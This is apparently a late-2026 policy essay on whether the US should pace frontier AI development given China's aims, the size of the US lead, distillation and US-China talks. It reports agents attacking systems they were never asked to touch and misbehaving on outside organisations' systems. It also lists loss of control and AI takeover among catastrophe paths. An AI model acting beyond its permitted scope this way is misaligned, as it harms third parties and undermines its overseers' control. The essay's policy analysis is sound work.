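In November, Reuters, which has less at stake, reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports its finding that Chinese organisations are using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on American output, partly to offset the shortage of chips. Distillation is therefore widespread, although nobody has shown how much of any one Chinese model's ability comes from it.

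Followers can also get close to the leaders in dangerous fields. Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, so rivals can't distill a model that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic argues that large-scale extraction also takes advanced chips. Companies can look for signs of distillation, which Brockman called a technical question. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to spot users who score its models' answers, try to extract the models' reasoning or generate large amounts of training data.

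Anthropic has tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often exploit, but resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Direct attacks may still be simple enough to stop. Preventing laboratories from buying other people's conversations with the models is harder, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

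If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, guarding those models would protect the US lead better than racing would, and an American slowdown would slow China too. Guarding them would achieve less, and a slowdown would shrink the lead more, if the progress is mostly Chinese engineers' own work. The two countries also learn from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

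### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interests even of the country most likely to win. They begin with the dangers, and list five ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe:

- AI systems escape human control.
- Whoever controls them misuses them to seize power.
- A frightened rival starts a preventive war.
- A series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses.
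- People gradually hand power to AI systems that each behave as intended.

Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first of these. The others require laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however capable AI becomes.

Haste also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they learn less from each. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, because a country that cannot risk stopping will continue whatever the tests show.

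Winning the race may also bring a smaller advantage than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep when a rival can distil or steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would keep out the best-resourced states. Recursive self-improvement could open a wider gap, but at that speed the leading country might lose control of its own systems, leaving nobody with the advantage.

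They start from a prisoner's dilemma and score the possible outcomes to show how a country should rank them. On the view they dispute, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3, so a country should race even if its rival does not. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage, and raise the score for joint restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. The higher score for restraint depends on Beijing's willingness to cooperate. But they deduct nothing from racing alone for the risk of accidents, which a country hurrying by itself would also face, so they understate the case against racing a rival that is not racing.

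They take no position on how to respond to a rival that will race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic. Defenders of racing usually have that rival in mind, but the assessment makes this gap in the argument less important, at least for now.

Rendall and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in October 2026, but this is not independent support, because the colleagues are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They name three dangers of a race, which depend on China's intentions to different degrees.

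One reason to race is the danger that the United States could lose. That danger mostly disappears if China is not racing, although an American rush to build AGI could bring it back by persuading China to compete.

Another is war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. Both sides would also struggle to judge who was stronger, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. China could fear an American breakthrough even if it was not racing, and a country that has fallen behind may have more reason to consider sabotage or attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that officials would risk war with a nuclear power over something that sounds like science fiction, but they think the risk would be greater if one side's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly.

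The last danger they describe, that humanity loses control of AI altogether, depends on how fast and how carefully developers work, regardless of who else is developing it. So if China is not racing, the United States still faces most of the dangers, even though most of its reasons to hurry are gone.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the risk of losing control. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it, for example by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. Washington could then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

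The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives this reply some support, since a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But hurrying now to be careful later works only if the hurry adds less risk than the later caution removes, and if rivals don't erase the lead through copying or theft.

Someone then has to be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 supports their doubt.

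Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would watch the United States build superintelligence without attacking, and that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

The best version of Aschenbrenner's argument supports caution if China is not racing. The United States already leads by some months and could start using that time to be careful now, without first racing to extend its lead.

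### The benefits of early AGI

Some reasons for speed have nothing to do with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AGI that served human goals could raise economic growth, cure diseases and counteract ageing, and that it would be better to have these benefits sooner. Delay could mean that some people die waiting for a cure. They also acknowledge that safety researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, and that such systems could do some of the research.

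These are reasons to build AGI promptly, but not to build it before someone else does. A government can therefore weigh them directly against the risks, whatever Beijing is doing. Suppose AGI would bring a hundred years of benefits, with every year counting equally. A year's delay would then lose 1% of the total, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would accept less delay.

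### The race among American companies

American companies would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still be afraid to do so first. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how AI was accelerating the company's research. At the same time, its chief scientist described growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn 2026).

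*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem as a contest among three leading laboratories for a commercial prize. The contest starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if a common rule sets how much of its compute each may use to make models more capable.

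The difference comes from how much each laboratory would want the danger to fall in return for waiting. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger by 8.3 points on the model's scale. A laboratory that merely disliked waiting, and counted only its own third of the danger, would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.75 points. A racing laboratory requires a larger reduction only because it also fears losing the prize.

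Several of these numbers are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that pace, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose the racing pace. The model can therefore estimate what a rule might achieve if companies are racing this hard, but it is not evidence that they are. Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but remained free to race, the chance would fall only to about 54%.

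Competition explains less of the danger when the starting risk is lower. Removing competition closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but 69% if that chance is 25%. Both figures are smaller if Gan makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates before removing competition.

More competitors make matters worse in both models. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five, assuming a hostility of 0.5 and evenly spread, publicly known capabilities.

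The pressure may be greatest on whoever is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. Falling behind led players to take risks. The United States as a whole is ahead of China, but some American companies are always behind others.

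Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down. Voluntary promises that don't limit speed do not help much either. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before. The audits could still reduce risk by making companies take more care.

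The US government could therefore accept the assessment and see no change in the companies' pace. But it would lose the usual objection to a rule that binds them all, that China would use the time to win.

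## How far could the United States slow down on its own?

A rule that bound every American laboratory would still leave Chinese ones free to continue at full speed. The United States could therefore slow down alone only until its lead ran out, or until it judged the remaining lead too small. Most current estimates put that lead at three to nine months of model capability. That is enough for a modest slowdown, but not for the delay that many safety researchers want. If China is not pursuing AGI, the United States would be harmed less by losing its lead.

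### What Amodei proposes

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. The term comes from a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to a summary by the think tank IFP, the employees believed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks.

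Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His plan has three steps:

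- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

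Only the last step toward a slowdown requires China's participation. Anthropic took the first step on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It is also delaying the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

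A regulator enforcing a delay would need to know when it began. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model. The company could then use that version only for safety tests for a set period, initially 10 days and perhaps later rising to 90. It could keep training the model during that time. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new one could counter, the auditor could let the company use a single version early.

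Amodei expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The domestic part of his plan can therefore delay AI development by no more than the length of the American lead. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

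### The lead in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the American lead by how long ago a public American model first reached the best Chinese open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index of general ability, while the best public model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days earlier.

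The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so a single reading can mislead. Lags on the day of release are easier to compare, and they fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures show no sign that the United States is pulling away. But Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

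The gap is wider in hacking, which matters more to a defence ministry than general ability does. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October report for the research group Epoch AI. A model that far behind can still do damage. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

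Broader judgements are similar. In *America and China*, a November article for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months, which he gave DeepSeek's investors in May, is the outlier.

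Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that open models are catching up with closed ones. It puts them about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, but finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months even without an American slowdown. Mozilla favours open models, and trends fitted to a few releases often don't last. Still, the leading open models are Chinese, so the United States shouldn't assume that its lead will stay the same size.

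### The lead in compute

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China at about 9 to 1. Freedom Frequency puts it slightly lower, at roughly 7 to 1. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, also a ratio of about 7 to 1.

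Parrack argues that this advantage makes pacing feasible, because a country with more compute can do research faster whenever it chooses to. The calculation compares individual laboratories rather than countries, since neither country's compute belongs to one developer. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and would work about 1.9 times as fast. The extra compute lets it run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but its speed doesn't rise in proportion because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

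The two numbers fit a simple rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. Under that rule, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5). If it used 57%, twice what the Chinese laboratory has, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

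The result depends on several assumptions:

- Both laboratories have equally capable models to help with research.
- Neither learns from the other.
- They get the same amount of progress from each unit of compute.
- Speed really does grow with something like the square root. With a cube root, the American laboratory would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Chinese performance casts doubt on the assumptions about learning and efficiency. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) describes a tour of 14 Chinese laboratories by American AI specialists, who wanted to know why China trailed by only six to eight months with an eighth of America's deployable compute. The article attributes the small gap to efficiency, and estimates that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as standard scaling rules predict.

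If that advantage were real and American laboratories could not copy it, it would cancel the whole 3.5-fold edge. They probably can copy much of it, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods. Part of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation and other borrowed work. Epoch AI describes how knowledge can spread from laboratories with a lot of compute to those with little through gossip, job changes and public information. Sometimes knowing that a rival has made something work is enough to help a laboratory do the same.

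Parrack's argument about using AI, as opposed to developing it, is more secure. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and puts half into research and half into running AI for its economy and army. The United States has 9 units. If it also put 0.5 into research, it would have 8.5 left to run AI, which is 17 times as much as China. This is Parrack's figure, but it counts the research budget only once. If four American laboratories each matched the Chinese effort, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China. It would keep this advantage even if it lost its lead in model capability.

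### How much delay the lead would cover

The lead in months can be turned into a rough allowance for slowing down. Take one month of work at today's full American speed as the unit of progress. The lead is *L* months, the United States slows to a fraction *u* of full speed, and China advances at speed *c*. The gap then closes by *c* − *u* each month, so China draws level after *L* ÷ (*c* − *u*) months. By that time the United States has fallen behind its own full-speed schedule by

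(1 − *u*) × *L* ÷ (*c* − *u*) months.

If China keeps its present pace and holds the gap steady, *c* is 1 and the delay equals the lead. With a six-month lead, the United States could delay by six months, either by working at half speed for a year or by stopping completely for six months.

China might speed up. If it advanced 40% faster than the full American pace (roughly the difference between Mozilla's two trends), the United States at half speed would lose a six-month lead in less than seven months and gain only 3.3 months from slowing down.

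An American slowdown could also slow China's AI progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They distinguish the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, people and data from the progress that depends on America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in their work. If half of China's progress depends on American progress and slows along with it, the American lead allows twice as much delay as it would if China's progress were independent.

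In the worst case, China would steal the best American models on the first day of a slowdown, and the United States would have no lead left to give up by going slower.

| What China does | China's speed | Delay covered by a 3-month lead | By a 6-month lead | By a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present pace | 1 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Speeds up by 40% | 1.4 | 1.7 months | 3.3 months | 5 months |
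| Slows down, because half its progress depends on America's | 0.75 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Steals the best models at the start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the United States slows to half speed and stays there until China catches up. A cautious government would want to end the slowdown earlier. If it insisted on staying at least two months ahead, it could give up only four months of a six-month lead.

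Parrack's calculation makes the more hopeful case in the table plausible. If an American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese one working entirely alone would advance at about 53% of the American pace. Chinese developers have kept up, so either they borrow nearly half their progress from elsewhere or they are much more efficient than Parrack assumes. The United States would give up less by slowing down only if they are borrowing.

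If the assessment is right, a sudden Chinese acceleration is less likely, because leaders who are not pursuing AGI have less reason to order one when the United States slows down. It could still happen, since commercial competition may already be driving the trend that Mozilla found. Model theft would be about as likely as before, because stolen models are useful whether or not the thief wants AGI.

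The risk of theft is also a poor reason to hurry, since theft can erase a lead however fast the United States moves. Parrack thinks pacing would give laboratories time to improve their security. After a theft, an American laboratory 1.9 times as fast as its rival could rebuild a six-month lead in about 13 months if nothing else leaked.

### What a waiting period would achieve

Amodei's waiting period would use up less of the lead than its critics fear, because it would slow progress only moderately. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days.

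The effect is limited because researchers keep working while they wait, using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay is still longer than a single wait because every new model starts contributing late, which delays its successors.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities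 by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

If China kept its present pace, the 60-day wait would therefore take longer than a three-month lead allows but would fit within a six-month one. The 14-day wait would fit within either lead, even if China sped up by 40%. Gould and Bostock point out that neither comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

All these estimates come from one family of models, and changing a single assumption can move the dates by more than the wait does. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to assume that AI will be slow to learn which research results hold up in real use. The adapted version predicts that AI will be able to outperform top experts across nearly all white-collar work in February 2029, compared with a median of July 2027 in the original. Restoring the original assumption moves the adapted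 version's prediction to June 2027. If ronbodkin is right, the United States has 19 more months before the most dangerous period than the original model predicts, even if it doesn't slow down.

A direct limit on compute for AI research might work better than a wait. Lifland prefers such caps, and Parrack uses them as the main example of pacing. The caps would apply continuously and could be tightened in steps, while companies could still use the rest of their compute to serve customers.

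### The objection that any slowdown helps China

Soon after Amodei's September essay, Elliot Leavy argued against pacing in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Leavy says a country can win in AI either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and thinks Amodei's plan would harm America's chances of both.

The assessment weakens both the argument about superintelligence and Bessent's argument. The remaining concern is that a Chinese company, though still some months behind and short of chips, could reach superintelligence without aiming to.

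If China is not pursuing AGI, the argument about open-weight models is stronger, because China's leaders appear to want wide use of Chinese AI. Leavy notes that people downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months, and that developing countries are quickly adopting Chinese AI. Amodei wants developers to test models before release and to be able to withdraw them if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The open-weight argument, however, is an objection to rules about release. A cap on research compute, or a wait before a new model helps to build the next, would not stop an American company from publishing the weights of a model it already has.

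Amodei says that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This answer does not rely on China's goals. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Anthropic similarly presents the American advantage as something policy can preserve. It published two scenarios for 2028, one in which Washington protects its lead in compute and disrupts distillation, and another in which it does not and Chinese firms catch up.

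Parrack adds that slowing down may delay development less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. More careful development might have prevented some of these setbacks and saved part of the lost time, but one company's experience is not enough to estimate how much time others would save.

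The United States would also keep an advantage if China's AI became equally capable, because on Parrack's ratio it could still run about nine times as much AI as China. Running more AI matters a great deal in an economy and in most kinds of defence, though it might not help much against a decisive weapon. If China's leaders are not trying to turn parity into dominance, the United States can accept a smaller lead than it could against a determined rival.

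### The objection that the lead is too short

Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and he seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this. Lifland objects that it would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that.

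The table above is consistent with Lifland's view. Even in the most favourable case, in which it has a nine-month lead and China slows down too, the United States gains only a year and a half. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Lifland helped to write, international arrangements delay superintelligence until 2040. These arrangements allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier, so the delay does not depend on preserving an American lead.

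Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate with Beijing. The pause would gain time and show Beijing that the United States is serious. Lifland thinks research should resume only if the talks fail and the Communist Party seems "determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and that even then the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing.

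The assessment supports Lifland's plan more than Amodei's. If China's leaders are not pursuing AGI, Lifland's condition for resuming is not met at present, and a short pause is less likely to set off a Chinese sprint. The assessment also weakens one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. He could accept it and still oppose stopping, because he also believes that AI will bring benefits and that it can be built safely. But he would have less reason to limit the waiting period to 60 to 90 days.

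A slowdown of many years would work only if China's leaders kept their present aims throughout and DeepSeek and Zhipu, which do want AGI, either failed to build it or chose not to. A judgement about what Beijing wants in 2026 is not enough to justify a plan that long. The United States could start slowing down alone, but to continue for years it would need limits that bind Chinese companies too.

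## Would different goals make an agreement with Beijing easier?

Limits on Chinese companies would need the Chinese government's consent, which many Americans assume it would never give. Thompson often hears people argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Whether China would agree depends partly on what its leaders want. If they are not pursuing AGI, they would give up less by accepting limits than a government racing to build it would. But the United States would also gain less, because China would mostly be promising to carry on as before.

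### How each side's goals change the bargain

In the games below, each country can race or hold back. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The values are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

Suppose that each government wants to reach AGI before the other:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
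| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country gains a point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it because each side would gain by breaking its word.

Inspections might deter cheating. Suppose that when inspectors catch one country racing, the other starts racing too. A country that cheats then gets 2 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't, while a country that complies gets 3. Complying is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, as it might be to a government that expected the winner to dominate the world, the chance would have to be above 87.5%.

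The game is different if each government would rather hold back together than race alone, perhaps because both fear losing control of AI:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither country now gains by cheating on a partner that complies. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so mistaken fear can start a race that neither wants. With these values, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. This is an assurance game, in which inspections mainly serve to reassure each side that the other is complying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised scores also describe an assurance game.

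If the assessment is right and the United States does want AGI first, only one side is racing:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |

China holds back whatever the United States does, though it would prefer the United States to hold back too. Without an agreement, the United States races alone and gets 4 points, while China gets 2. If both countries sign and comply, the United States gets 3 and China gets 4. China would gladly sign, but the United States would lose a point in return for something China was going to do anyway.

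An American government that preferred joint restraint could hold back without a treaty if it knew that China was also holding back. A treaty would still be a useful safeguard, because China's leaders could change their minds and some Chinese companies already want AGI, but Beijing could ask for concessions in return.

China's demands in return for an agreement would depend on how much its leaders fear an American AGI. If they fear it a great deal, American restraint may be enough. If they think AGI is far off, American restraint is worth little to them, while foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers would be a real burden. They would then want something else, most obviously advanced chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip export controls and China's access to American models among the issues that could hold up the talks.

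### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after both countries recognised the need for them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. According to Brookings, the delegations were poorly matched because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

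The mismatch reflected different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that sees AI talks as part of a wider relationship is more likely to link them to trade or chips.

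In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, this was still the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

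The Lima statement required neither country to give up anything it wanted, and neither can easily check whether the other is complying. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a commitment. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A country that feared falling far behind in AI would therefore have more reason to break the Lima commitment.

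The Trump administration at first showed little interest in resuming talks. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Expectations were low, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on China's technology policy, thought the first meeting might settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

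The next two summits produced more announcements, but the American and Chinese accounts differ:

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents; both leaders will say "super intelligence" | "In-depth discussions" on AI; a channel for incidents; China "respects" the American term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Guardrails" for AI; humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control |

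The incident channel has the firmest basis, because both governments announced it in writing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. China's one-page statement gave few details but mentioned a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The memorandum could matter as much as the incident channel if a malfunctioning system caused a military alarm.

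The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American term but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If one side can report polite acceptance of a word as an agreement, its account of a vaguer promise needs checking too.

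The guardrails that Trump and Xi discussed are a promise of that kind. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", jacquesthibs notes. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

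The Chinese account, a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xiong (2026) republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It presents the need for human control as Xi's own view. Governments choose what to publish, so the omission does not show that Trump and Bessent were wrong. Bessent's point is also close to what Xi said, and it would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military uses. But until someone defines the guardrails, they don't oblige either country to do anything.

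No announcement mentions limits on development, and Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed in September to slow anything down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

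This fits the game in which only one side is racing, since that side has more to lose from an agreement. But coordinating is much less demanding than accepting a limit, and Xi has not publicly proposed a limit. The talks have therefore not tested whether China would accept a limit that the United States would also accept.

### How China has responded to calls for a slowdown

China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal in Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan notes that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

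The Party-run *Global Times* then interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing down while using restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that a company that describes AI as decisive for national security is no longer an ordinary business but "strategic infrastructure".

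Xiang's objection is serious. Amodei's plan would tighten chip controls now and seek limits with China later, so China would face restrictions before it received any promise in return. A government could reject those terms whether it was racing to AGI or had no interest in it. The objection is therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

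Xiao does not object to cooperation in general. Eleven days before the *Global Times* report, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. Xiao also found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

Some Chinese researchers go further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush and risk catastrophe. He wanted an international body with the power to enforce its decisions. He said a country might be able to build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would require global cooperation. When China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development*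 (2026), it added that his views were not necessarily its own. Zeng's opinions are not government policy, but the Party was willing to print his case for slowing down in People's Daily.

The most authoritative warning came on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Party journal *Qiushi* published its article on an "intelligence explosion". According to the article, AI might develop goals in such an explosion that conflict with what people want, and could endanger humanity's survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest statement about existential risk in any outlet of such authority.

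Other readers are more cautious. Some think the article gives the journal's own view and does not signal a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself. The article also does not call for a slowdown.

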